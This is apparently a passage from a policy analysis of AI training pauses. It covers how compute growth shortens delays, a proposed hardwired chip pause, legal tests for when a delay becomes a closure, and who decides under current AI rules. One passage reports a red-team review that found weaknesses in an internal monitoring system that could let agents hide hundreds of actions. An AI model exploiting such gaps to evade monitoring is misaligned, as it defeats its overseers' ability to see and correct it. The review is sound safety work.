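For example, suppose capacity triples every year and a six-month pause begins after year one. With time measured in years, the formula becomes 3^*T* = 3^*t* + 2.2. For a milestone due at year two, 3^*T* is 11.2 and *T* is 2.2, so the milestone arrives about 2.4 months late.

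| Milestone due | Delay if capacity never grows | Delay if capacity doubles every year | Delay if capacity triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, as the pause begins | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Year 2 | 6 months | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| Year 3 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 months |

In Gan's own scenario, computing power quadruples every year, but capacity only doubles because he assumes that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research.

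The result depends on several other assumptions. Gan models one laboratory and leaves out its rivals, so the delays apply to the whole field only if everyone stops and restarts together. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the order, loses no staff, makes no progress on capabilities during the pause, and afterwards returns to its usual share of computing for research. If small-scale research went on during the pause, as it did at Anthropic, the delays would be shorter still.

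The most doubtful assumption is that computing power grows as fast during the pause as before it. Investors might build fewer data centres if nobody were allowed to train new models. If a government also froze construction, so that capacity stayed flat for the six months and then grew at its earlier rate, every later milestone would come a full six months late. A moratorium on data centres could therefore make the delay from a training pause lasting, even though the moratorium would not stop any training.

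Growing computing capacity also makes a long pause harder to lift. If capacity triples every year, the progress that would have taken the next 12 months takes 8.4 months after a six-month pause, 5.6 months after a one-year pause, and less than three days after a five-year pause. The last figure is unrealistic, since chip-building would hardly continue at full speed through five years without training. Still, officials who expected a sudden jump in progress would have a reason to renew the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger. Opponents of a long pause think it could become indefinite in this way.

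Gan's results are less alarming for a pause that starts early. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. A 12-month pause at the start of that period lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. Both results assume that the danger of advancing is only proportional to the speed of progress. If fast progress were disproportionately dangerous, the catch-up after an early pause could also raise the risk.

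### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years in the training of new frontier models. The proposal would stop computing power for training from growing. One of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it to Nautilus as "a temporary but durable stop".

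Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make only inference chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. Governments would register and monitor the older chips, which would be phased out once there were enough new ones to replace them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that this is feasible because the chip supply chain has so few suppliers. Even ASML depends on a single German company for its mirrors.

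Cheating would also be hard to hide. Another co-author, the statistician Will Fithian, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can verify that the other has stopped.

The proposal has a clear scope but a much less clear end. The English version of the article, published by Mint, estimates that governments could enforce the pause "for a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. The article gives no date or finding that would end the pause, and it names nobody to make that decision.

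*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a more definite plan for a pause between the United States and China. In this scenario, called Plan A, the two countries pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

Whether training could resume is harder to judge. Losing the old chips would matter less than losing ten years of practice in designing training chips and running huge clusters, because chips made in 2026 would be badly outdated by 2036 anyway. Chipmakers would still have the factories and lithography machines they need to make inference-only chips. Returning to training chips would take time, but probably less than building new factories.

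Eichengreen and colleagues also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. These would maintain some of the equipment and skills. But some inference-only chips would have one approved model's weights built into their circuits, so they could not run a new model even after the pause ended.

The pause might also end without anyone deciding to end it. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 33,000-fold in ten years. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, it would halve every 14 months and fall about 380-fold. Progress would probably be slower than either rate while researchers had few chips for experiments, but the three co-authors acknowledge that more efficient training could make cheating easier to hide.

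Removing the training chips also helps against cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that if computing keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Under a hardwired pause, that country would have fewer suitable chips each year.

The hardwired pause is therefore not yet a full deferral for the field as a whole. It could become one if the United States and China agreed on an end date or condition, named someone to judge whether it had been met, and kept a way to restart production.

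The effect on a company would depend on whether it had an approved frontier model when the pause began. A company that had one could sell access to it for ten years without competition from a better model, and the paper warns that such companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation restrained them. A start-up like Larch, still training its first frontier model, would have no approved model to run on the new chips and could not finish its own. It might be free to try again in 2036, but few investors would wait that long.

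## How other fields recognise a closure presented as a delay

Lawmakers and courts have used four tests to decide when a prolonged suspension by an employer, railway, city council or medical regulator counts as a closure. Under a clock test, a delay becomes a closure after a set time. An effect test depends on whether the people affected can still do what the delay supposedly only postponed. A purpose test depends on what the person who ordered the delay wanted to achieve. A conduct test depends on that person's behaviour over time, such as repeatedly renewing the delay or leaving applications unanswered.

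Most of the rules below mix two or more of these tests, and none was written for AI.

### Layoffs and the automatic clock

An employer in Ontario that runs short of work can lay people off temporarily without ending their jobs. A layoff can count as temporary even if the employer gives no recall date, according to guidance from the Government of Ontario. But section 56 of the province's Employment Standards Act, quoted in Law of Work's *Elsegood v Cambridge Springs Court of Appeal Clarifies Law on Temporary Layoffs*, limits a temporary layoff to 13 weeks in any 20 consecutive weeks. The limit can rise to 35 weeks in 52, for instance if the employer keeps paying for benefits, according to the law firm Samfiru Tumarkin LLP.

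A layoff that passes the time limit becomes a termination, whatever the employer intended and without an official having to make a finding. *Consultation on Termination and Severance Obligations Under the Employment Standards Act, 2000*, a submission by the Canadian trade union Unifor, explains that most employers can lay someone off without paying anything, and owe termination or severance pay only if the layoff is permanent or lasts too long. A worker who isn't paid what is owed can complain to the labour ministry or sue.

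In the Elsegood case of 2011, the employer argued that its worker's job had ended only for the purposes of the Act, so he could claim only the statutory minimum. Ontario's Court of Appeal held that a job that has ended under the Act has ended for all purposes, and that he could also claim damages for wrongful dismissal. Even if a layoff is within the Act's time limit, a worker can treat it as a dismissal if the contract gives the employer no right to lay people off.

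Manitoba also backdates the change from layoff to termination. Its basic limit is eight weeks in any 16-week period, and HR Insider's *Temporary Layoffs* explains that a layoff exceeding it counts as a termination from its first day. The employer has therefore dismissed the worker without warning and must pay wages in place of notice. If a law on AI worked this way, a developer whose hold ran past the limit could claim that it should have had the safeguards of a closure from the start.

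The US equivalent, the WARN Act, requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A layoff of more than six months counts as a loss of employment. This applies even if the employer originally announced a shorter layoff, unless the employer shows that it could not reasonably have foreseen the cause of the extension and that it gave notice as soon as the extension became foreseeable. Workers enforce the Act in federal court and can recover up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

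A time limit is easy to apply because it only requires counting days, but it is also easy to plan around. Ontario counts the weeks of layoff in a rolling period, so an employer can't restart the count by recalling someone for a day. The employer could still lay a worker off for 13 weeks, bring them back for seven, and repeat this indefinitely. The worker would be laid off 65% of the time without ever exceeding the limit. Avoiding the limit is even easier if each new order restarts the count, as it did for Larch.

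Governments can also change the limit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British Columbia extended its limit to 24 weeks, until 30 August 2020. Employers there could also apply for more time. According to Miller Thomson's *Statutory Rules for Temporary Layoffs Across Canada* (2020), the application had to include the reason, the length of the extension, and the name and telephone number of each employee who signed it. Ontario stopped counting layoff time for many workers by treating them as being on emergency leave, although Unifor had argued that the existing rules were flexible enough. Both provinces relaxed the limit when the most people were depending on it. That may have saved some jobs, since an employer who suddenly owed severance to everyone might have gone bankrupt.

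### Drug trials and the slow clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much slower process with several stages. It can place a clinical hold on a drug trial, which delays the trial or suspends it if already under way, if for example the drug would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company running the trial has fully answered the objections, the FDA has another 30 days to reply.

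If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may move the application to inactive status, after giving the company 30 days to object. The company must then have its unused supplies of the drug returned or destroyed, but it can still apply to resume. After five years of inactivity, the FDA may terminate the application. The company can respond and, if the agency rejects its explanation, ask for a hearing. Termination by this route comes at least six years after the hold began, although the FDA can terminate a dangerous trial immediately.

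At each stage an official decides whether to act, so nothing changes automatically, and the drug company's rights grow as the consequences get worse. But a company whose hold lasts too long can lose its active application, whereas an Ontario worker whose layoff lasts too long gains a right to money. A law that automatically reclassified a long AI hold as a shutdown could affect a developer in either way, depending on the legal consequences it attached to "shutdown".

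The one-year clock also runs regardless of who caused the delay. In 2020 a federal court upheld a partial hold on tradipitant, a drug made by Vanda Pharmaceuticals. The FDA would not allow trials longer than 12 weeks until Vanda completed a nine-month toxicity study in animals. Vanda refused because it considered the study unnecessary and did not want to kill dogs for it. The court did not have to decide whether the hold was really a termination. But the dispute shows why a hold's length alone is poor evidence of a disguised closure, since Vanda knew which study would satisfy the agency.

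### Mobile networks and practical effect

American telecommunications law forbids state and local rules that prohibit a company from offering service or "have the effect of prohibiting" it. Phone companies complained that many cities were blocking the small antennas they needed for 5G networks. In response, the Federal Communications Commission's *Third Report and Order and Declaratory Ruling* (2018) declared two kinds of moratorium unlawful. An express moratorium is a written rule that stops officials from accepting, processing or approving applications. A de facto moratorium has the same result without a written rule.

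The Commission refused to exempt moratoria that a city called temporary, pointing out that every city would use the word if it were enough to win an exemption. AT&T had described a Florida city that extended a six-month moratorium several times over two years, until the company cancelled its plans. A trade association of small internet providers argued that a general freeze amounts to a complete ban for a company that cannot afford to wait, which was Larch's position too.

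A delay in handling applications is a de facto moratorium only if it is unreasonably long or indefinite, or if it prevents companies from installing certain kinds of equipment. The Commission's most useful test is whether applicants can reasonably foresee when they will get approval. T-Mobile said that its applications to one authority near Indianapolis had waited nearly three years without a decision. A city that forbids digging up a newly paved street is not imposing a moratorium if companies can hang their cables overhead at a similar cost.

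The Commission also allowed states an exception for emergencies. After a hurricane, for example, a state may suspend new work on utility poles, but only in the affected area, on equal terms for all companies, and until it has dealt with the emergency. The state has to prove that the suspension is necessary.

Portland, Oregon, challenged the ruling, arguing that it would outlaw even a ban on digging in frozen ground. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), because a seasonal rule causes only some delay. It upheld the ruling in general and left disputes about particular cities for later cases. The judges gave weight to the Commission's reading of the law, as courts then did. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 but left earlier decisions in place.

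Neither the Commission nor the court found that any named city or county had broken the law. The evidence came mostly from companies that wanted to build, and at least one of the accused cities, Myrtle Beach, disputed it. A company that wants a particular moratorium struck down has to petition the Commission or go to court. If it wins, the local government can no longer enforce the moratorium, but the company doesn't automatically get its permit.

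A separate order from the same year gives cities 60 days to decide on individual applications for antennas on existing structures and 90 days for others. The Commission has held that a moratorium does not pause these deadlines. Phone companies wanted applications to count as granted once the deadline passed, but the Commission did not agree. The applicant must instead ask a court for an order, and the city can try to show that it needed more time. A missed deadline therefore creates only a presumption against the city, which is weaker than Ontario's automatic rule.

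The main danger of an effect test is that it can prohibit an honest delay. The Commission accepted that some cities wanted time to study and plan, but held that planning did not justify a moratorium, even one with a genuine end date, because Congress had made no exception for it. The Commission therefore treated a city that sincerely needed six months to write rules the same as one that wanted no antennas at all.

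### Lake Tahoe and the price of waiting

The US Supreme Court has been more forgiving of planners. In the early 1980s, the agency that regulates building around Lake Tahoe imposed two consecutive moratoria, lasting 32 months in all, on most construction on sensitive land while it wrote a plan to protect the water. Landowners claimed that the government had taken their property, for which the Constitution requires payment. They asked the Court to rule that any ban on all use of land, however short, counts as a taking.

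In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court rejected that rule by six votes to three. It held that courts should consider all the circumstances, including the economic loss, the owners' reasonable expectations when they invested, and the nature of the government's action. The length of a delay matters but is not decisive. The majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism, but the trial court had found that the agency acted in good faith and needed the 32 months. The majority also worried that a strict rule would push officials to rush their planning.

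If the landowners had won, the agency would have had to pay them, though it could have kept the moratorium. A finding that a delay is really a taking changes who bears the cost of the delay but does not necessarily end it.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, thought the majority had relied too heavily on whether a ban was labelled temporary or permanent. He counted almost six years in which the landowners could not build, because a court order had blocked building for several years after the moratoria. Ten years earlier, the Court had treated a South Carolina ban on building near the beach as a taking because the ban was permanent. But South Carolina had relaxed the law two years before that decision, so the "permanent" ban had lasted less than two years. Rehnquist warned that governments would now have an incentive to call their bans temporary.

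He had a point about the incentive, but under the majority's approach a landowner can still challenge a ban labelled temporary by showing that it went on too long or served no real purpose. Proving either costs far more than checking how long the ban lasted, and the result is harder to predict.

The Federal Communications Commission explained that it could forbid moratoria the Supreme Court might allow, because the Court had decided only what the Constitution requires and Congress had set a stricter rule for telecommunications. A six-month freeze that would be a lawful delay for a landowner can therefore be an unlawful prohibition when applied to a phone company. Similarly, whether an AI hold counts as a delay or a shutdown could depend on whether the developer was asking for compensation or for permission to resume.

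### An Arkansas railway: purpose and conduct

American railways must by law carry freight for anyone who makes a reasonable request. A railway cannot abandon a line without permission from the federal regulator, now the Surface Transportation Board. But in an emergency such as a flood, it can suspend service without permission by declaring an embargo. This is much easier than abandonment, so a railway that wants to get rid of a line has a reason to declare an embargo instead.

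In December 1993 a storm washed out two places on the Norman Branch, a line of about 53 miles in Arkansas. Its owner, the Arkansas Midland Railroad, declared an embargo that suspended service to most of the line's customers. The line was already in poor condition before the storm, and the railway estimated that bringing it to the lowest regular safety standard would cost $1.6 million. The railway obtained promises of about $1.1 million from its parent company and another railway, but would not reopen the line without at least $500,000 more.

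The following April, the regulator let another railway run trains on the line. That company repaired the storm damage in about four hours for roughly $10,000 and began service.

The customers sued for their losses. The Board weighed five factors: the cost of repair, the railway's intent, the length of the embargo, the amount of traffic on the line, and the railway's finances. In 1997 it found the embargo reasonable. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed it in *GS Roofing Products Company v. Surface Transportation Board* (1998). The court held that an embargo is valid only while the railway cannot reasonably remove the cause. It said the Board should have measured the cost of restoring the service that existed before the storm, not the cost of a major upgrade. The court left the question of whether the line would ever make money to an application to abandon it.

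The court found that the embargo began lawfully but became unlawful while the railway failed to make a cheap repair. The railway owed damages from the date it should have reopened the line, but the court did not find that it had abandoned the line. Courts can therefore penalise a delay that has gone on too long without calling it a closure. In March 1994 the regulator had also declined to find that the railway had stopped service without permission to abandon the line, according to a later Surface Transportation Board decision. The Board later set a price for a forced sale of the line to its customers.

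Intent was one of the Board's five factors, but it is hard to prove because a railway that wanted to close a line would seldom say so in writing. Even when that wish is known, it may not decide the case. In April 1997 an Indiana railway embargoed 16 miles of track and soon told the Board that it planned to apply to abandon it, according to the court opinion published by Justia. The railway also had a good reason not to reopen the line, and a federal appeals court upheld the embargo in 2002. The opinion, quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), distinguished the Arkansas case because an embargo can remain valid if safe service would require substantial spending.

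In the Arkansas case, the court could judge the railway by its conduct without knowing what its managers were thinking. The company had been promised more than $1 million in help and had not made a repair costing a small fraction of that. Conduct can also show that a railway has closed a line without announcing it. On a line in Maine, no train had run for more than a decade after a flood in 1986, and the owner admitted letting the track decay. The Surface Transportation Board found that the owner had never even declared an embargo.

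But nobody can tell from a single renewal whether an official is stalling, and by the fourth, when a pattern has appeared, the damage may be done. An overworked office and an obstructive one can also leave identical records. An official who knows about the test can give a different reason for each renewal, or schedule monthly meetings that achieve nothing.

Reclassifying a delay as a closure can also remove a regulator's authority. Environmental Law Reporter's *RLTD Ry. Corp. v. Surface Transp. Bd* (1999) summarises another appeals court's decision that a railway line had undergone a "de facto abandonment". The Surface Transportation Board therefore had no jurisdiction over the line and could not grant the owner's application to abandon it. If a law on AI had the same gap, a finding that a project had already closed might end the regulator's duty to finish reviewing it, which is the opposite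 of what the developer would want.

### A 90-day hold, renewed three times

Calder, a hypothetical developer, is halfway through training a model when a state evaluator orders a 90-day hold to test the model for dangerous capabilities. The evaluator has eight testers and far more models than they can handle. It renews the hold on days 90, 180 and 270, each time with the same sentence about a staff shortage. Calder answers every question promptly and keeps its saved weights. On day 200 its cloud contract ends and it loses its chips. When the last renewal expires on day 360, nobody has started the tests.

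Whether the hold exceeds a time limit depends on the limit's length and whether each renewal restarts it. If each order starts a new 90-day limit, the hold never exceeds it. The first order would fit within Ontario's basic limit of 13 weeks, or 91 days, but the first renewal would exceed it almost immediately. A six-month limit on the total, like the one in the WARN Act, would run out soon after day 180. Even at 360 days, the hold would be within the FDA's one-year period and just short of the year at which the Supreme Court suggested special scepticism. An official could therefore choose this length to stay under both one-year thresholds.

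An excuse like the one in the WARN Act would not help the evaluator for long. The evaluator might not have foreseen the shortage on the first day. But by the first renewal it knew how many testers it had and how many models were waiting, so it could have warned Calder then that the hold would last much longer than 90 days.

Under an effect test, the hold is a delay until day 200 and probably a shutdown afterwards, because Calder would then have nowhere to run its model. Merrow, the larger invented company, owns its chips and could still resume on day 360, so the same order would be a delay for it. This result is accurate but awkward for the evaluator, which cannot know whether it has ordered a delay or a shutdown without knowing the terms of Calder's cloud contract.

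The purpose test favours the evaluator, whose staff want to test the model and would lift the hold if they could. Calder might argue that the ministry's purpose is the one that matters, because the ministry sets the budget, and that a minister who refused to pay for more testers was content to see the work stop. To prove this, Calder would need the ministry's internal documents, and even those might show only that the minister had other priorities.

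The evaluator's conduct suggests the opposite. It has given the same reason three times, has not begun the tests and has not said when it will. Calder cannot reasonably foresee a decision, which in a telecommunications case would suggest a de facto moratorium. If the evaluator had tested six other models and moved Calder from ninth in the queue to third, the same three renewals would look like slow but real progress.

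| Test | Day 90 | Day 200 | Day 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock that restarts with each order | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Clock of six months in total | Delay | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| Effect on Calder | Delay | Shutdown, as the chips go | Shutdown |
| Effect on Merrow | Delay | Delay | Delay, though it has fallen behind rivals |
| Purpose | Delay | Delay | Delay, unless documents show another motive |
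| Conduct | Delay | Doubtful, after two identical renewals | Shutdown |

The tests give the most varied results from day 200, when Calder most needs an answer. They all give the same result on day 90, but it hardly matters then. The purpose test helps least, because a lack of staff stops a project as completely as a deliberate decision to stop it. Counting the total time on hold works better, but it would also treat a seven-month hold as a shutdown when the hold lasted that long because Calder refused to hand over its model.

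The Arkansas case suggests telling these apart by how easily the evaluator could have ended the hold. If it could have hired outside testers for a few hundred thousand dollars and finished in a month, the hold became unreasonable once that was possible. If only a few dozen people could do the tests, and all were busy, the evaluator would be closer to the Indiana railway, which faced a repair it could not reasonably make. Calder would still have lost its run, but the evaluator would not have been at fault, and any claim for compensation would be harder to win.

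### Where the comparison with AI is weak

All these fields move slowly compared with AI. The trial court in the Tahoe case found that people there typically waited 25 years between buying a plot and building a house, so the 32-month moratorium was a small part of the wait. In AI, a leading company can lose its advantage over open models during a four-month hold. A proportionate limit might therefore be only weeks, and few evaluators could finish a serious investigation that fast.

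Legal decisions take longer than the delays they concern. The Arkansas embargo began in December 1993. The appeals court ruled more than four years later, and the Board settled the last issues in May 2000. The Supreme Court decided the Tahoe case 18 years after the moratoria ended. A railway's customers can still use damages after six years, but by then an AI developer might no longer exist to receive them, and nobody would want to resume the model. A reclassification would have to come while the chips and staff were still in place, which in Calder's case meant before day 200.

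Secrecy may be the larger difference between AI and these fields. A city's moratorium is usually a public document, and phone companies in many states could compare their experiences. Laid-off workers know how many weeks they have been at home. An AI evaluator might have to keep its reasons secret, because explaining what a model can do with a virus or a power grid could help someone misuse it. A judge could read the evidence in private, but other developers could not use it to tell whether their own holds were unusual.

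Outsiders also cannot check how hard it would be to resume. In Arkansas, a rival company repaired the track and ran trains on it, which showed that the owner's estimate was irrelevant. A regulator is unlikely to give Calder's weights to a competitor to test whether it can make the model safe. Most of the evidence about effect would come from Calder, which could create some of it by letting its cloud contract lapse. Railway owners could not do this as easily, because anyone could walk along the track and see its condition.

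Mistakes in the developer's favour are also more dangerous than mistakes in a railway's favour. One judge dissented in the Arkansas case because the track was very dangerous and trains had repeatedly derailed, both before the embargo and after the line reopened. The rules limited that risk by keeping trains on such track to ten miles an hour and restricting hazardous cargo. Throttling an AI system does not necessarily make it safer, because a model running on a tenth of its chips can still write a working cyberattack. The court's standard, restoring whatever service existed before, also makes little sense if the work was already dangerous before the hold.

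If Ontario's time limit wrongly turns a layoff into a dismissal, the employer pays some money it should not have owed, but nobody could recall an AI model's weights if a time limit wrongly ended the pause on the model and the developer then published them. This is a reason to let an expired time limit trigger a hearing or a payment, as it mostly does in these fields, rather than an automatic right to resume.

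## Who decides under present AI rules

As of late 2026, whoever stops AI work usually decides what to call the stop. Courts could review some official orders, and outside evaluators can report on some companies, but no AI law, bill or company scheme appears to expressly assign anyone to decide when a delay has become a shutdown. Some officials, judges, directors and evaluators could still do part of that job. How useful they would be depends on whether they can see what has stopped, whether they can change it, and what they stand to gain from the decision.

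### The Secretary of Homeland Security

Under the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an emergency order and decide what it covers. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

The Secretary's department could subpoena documents and testimony. Once the company confirmed that it had obeyed, officials would have to verify this through audits, telemetry or inspections. The bill directs them to check whether the company has stopped, but an inspector on site could also find out whether it still had the chips and staff to start again.

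The bill uses the same procedure for a suspension and a shutdown, so the Secretary would not avoid any hearing by calling a shutdown a suspension. The label might still help in court, because the order must be proportionate to the incident and a "suspension" sounds easier to justify. It would also look milder in the report to Congress, which must list each action ordered. The bill does not require a later report on whether the order is still in force.

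A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the bill treats the request as denied. The process takes a week at most, and the same official decides both times. A company could use it to dispute whether the incident happened or whether the order went too far. But the company could hardly show within a week that a suspension had become a shutdown, because it would probably still have everything it needed to resume.

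The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. It could argue that a suspension with no end date is really a shutdown, and out of proportion to what happened. If the judges agreed, they could set the order aside, which is the closest the bill comes to providing a ruling on whether a suspension is a shutdown.

But if a suspension became a shutdown only after the filing deadline, it would be too late to petition that court. Calder, the invented developer whose 90-day hold was renewed three times, lost its chips on day 200. The bill's revenue test would probably exclude a company of Calder's size, but a larger one in the same position would have missed the deadline by 140 days. Even a petition filed in time might not help, since courts normally judge an agency's order on the evidence the agency had at the time.

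A single open-ended order therefore gives the company one chance to go to court. If the Secretary instead issued a 30-day order and kept renewing it, the company could argue that each renewal was a new order with its own 60 days to sue. Repeated renewals can help an official hide a closure, but here they would also give the company more chances to challenge it in court.

The company could ask the Secretary to lift the order and sue if the Secretary did nothing. But the Supreme Court held in 2004 that US courts can compel an agency to act only where the law requires that action, and H.R. 9917 does not require the Secretary to reconsider an order. The bill does guarantee a hearing before the Secretary fines a company, so the company could get a hearing by disobeying the order, though it would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

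### The British and European courts

The British amendment on last-resort powers, which the government has rejected, would have put more pressure on the minister to explain a shutdown. Sobel's draft gave the Secretary of State seven days to report the reasons for the direction to Parliament and required them to try to arrange a debate in each House. Members could have asked how long the shutdown would last, though a debate would not have changed it.

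The MPs' "kill switch" proposal would have given operators written notice, reasons and a right to apply to the High Court only when officials used their enforcement powers, such as closing premises or turning systems off themselves. Officials could have used those powers when they reasonably believed that an operator had broken the rules or was about to, and the notice could have come after the action. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes broader protections, reporting that operators would have had as much notice as possible and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court.

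An operator that shut down as soon as the minister told it to could have challenged the order only through ordinary judicial review. In England that normally means applying promptly, and within three months at the latest, and the judge considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. An operator that obeyed would therefore have had a weaker remedy than one suspected of disobeying, which was almost certainly not the intention.

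The special court route gave the High Court broad powers to confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. The clause set no deadline for applying, so a judge could have reviewed a closure after nine months, found that it no longer served its purpose, and set an end date or ordered the government to pay compensation. That comes close to reclassification, though the clause does not use the word.

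It is less clear who could have applied, because the clause gave the right to "the operator or provider" without defining "provider". If Calder rented its chips in a closed data centre, it might have had to rely on the owner to bring the case, and an owner with other customers might have preferred to settle.

The European Commission can gather more information before acting than either minister could. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, using independent experts if it chooses. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a restriction, withdrawal or recall. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The two sides could use such a decision to agree on what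 the provider must fix, but this happens before any recall, not after one.

One article covers both restrictions and recalls, so the Commission's procedure is no easier if it calls a measure a restriction. A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, which stays in force unless the court suspends it. The parties may first dispute whether a "request" is a decision that can be challenged, but the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring one, which suggests that it is.

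If the provider wins, the court annuls the measure and the Commission has to comply with the judgment. The judges cannot replace a recall with a three-month restriction, but the Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase fines.

EU law gives a company somewhat more room than H.R. 9917 to seek a new decision if its situation changes later. The EU courts have accepted that substantial new facts can justify asking an institution to reconsider an old decision. A provider that had repaired its model, or was about to lose the means to offer it again, could ask for reconsideration and then challenge a refusal in court. It would still have to persuade the Commission or the court that the facts were new and substantial enough, and nobody has tested this argument in a case about an AI model.

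### Executives, boards and trusts

A developer's executives can start, extend or end a voluntary pause whenever they like. They know better than any outsider what the training schedule is, where the chips are and which staff have left. They also have the most to gain from calling a delay a pause or a shutdown, whichever suits them.

It's unclear which label is convenient, though. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines, 11 days after the company went public. An index provider was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Still, the rise suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

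Shareholders could also sue a listed company that told investors a model was delayed when it had been abandoned. A court might then have to decide whether the model was delayed or abandoned. But the shareholders would have to show that the statement misled them about something important. A judgment would compensate them for their losses but would not restart or stop a project.

Boards can do more. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured a year later, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee could therefore make a short delay indefinite, or refuse to let executives end it. This power applies to releases, but most of OpenAI's stops in 2026 involved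 training and internal use.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the main safety decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who kept the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust informed. Anthropic created the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors. The trustees can therefore influence who sits on the board when it considers a pause, but choosing directors is a slow way to correct one announcement.

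Directors can demand to see anything the executives can, and a board committee that met monthly could easily ask whether a paused project still had its chips. It is less certain that directors would publicly contradict the chief executive's description of the project, especially once the share price depends on it.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, did a small review of part of OpenAI's security. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, and The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

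OpenAI resumed training without waiting for the two organisations to confirm that its monitoring now worked. They published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI had ended its September pause. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The two-person team's job was to find faults in one system. It had no authority to decide what the pause covered or when to end it, and it was too small to check either. Its evidence is still relevant to that timing, because faulty monitoring is a good reason not to restart agents that have already escaped a test.

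### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei promised a more permanent arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. He said evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how well its models are aligned, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Since a pause is also a commitment, they could presumably check whether the company was keeping to it.

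Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had taken on this role. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The researchers may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

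With six people and that access to internal tools, METR could probably have spotted a pause in name only, like that of Merrow, the larger of the invented companies. It could have reported that most of the work was continuing, but Merrow could have carried on anyway.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic counts information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, so figures showing that a pause was only nominal might be redacted. METR could then publish its conclusion but not the numbers behind it.

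Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. According to CNA, Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

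METR needs the companies' cooperation, though not their money. It accepts no payment for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the group's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". The report acknowledges that this is why METR gave participants in that pilot a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. An evaluator who says a company's pause is a pause in name only might get worse access to the next pause.

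Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has already slipped, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also asks who would decide whether a company's risk report is good enough, and thinks embedded evaluators might offer part of an answer, but no more.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only publish. Amodei's proposed legislation would create such a regulator for AI. According to UA.News, the agency could forbid the release of a dangerous model. Evaluators could give it the facts it needed to decide whether a stop should continue.

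### The auditor and the board committee

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would bring similar checks to the rest of the industry. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

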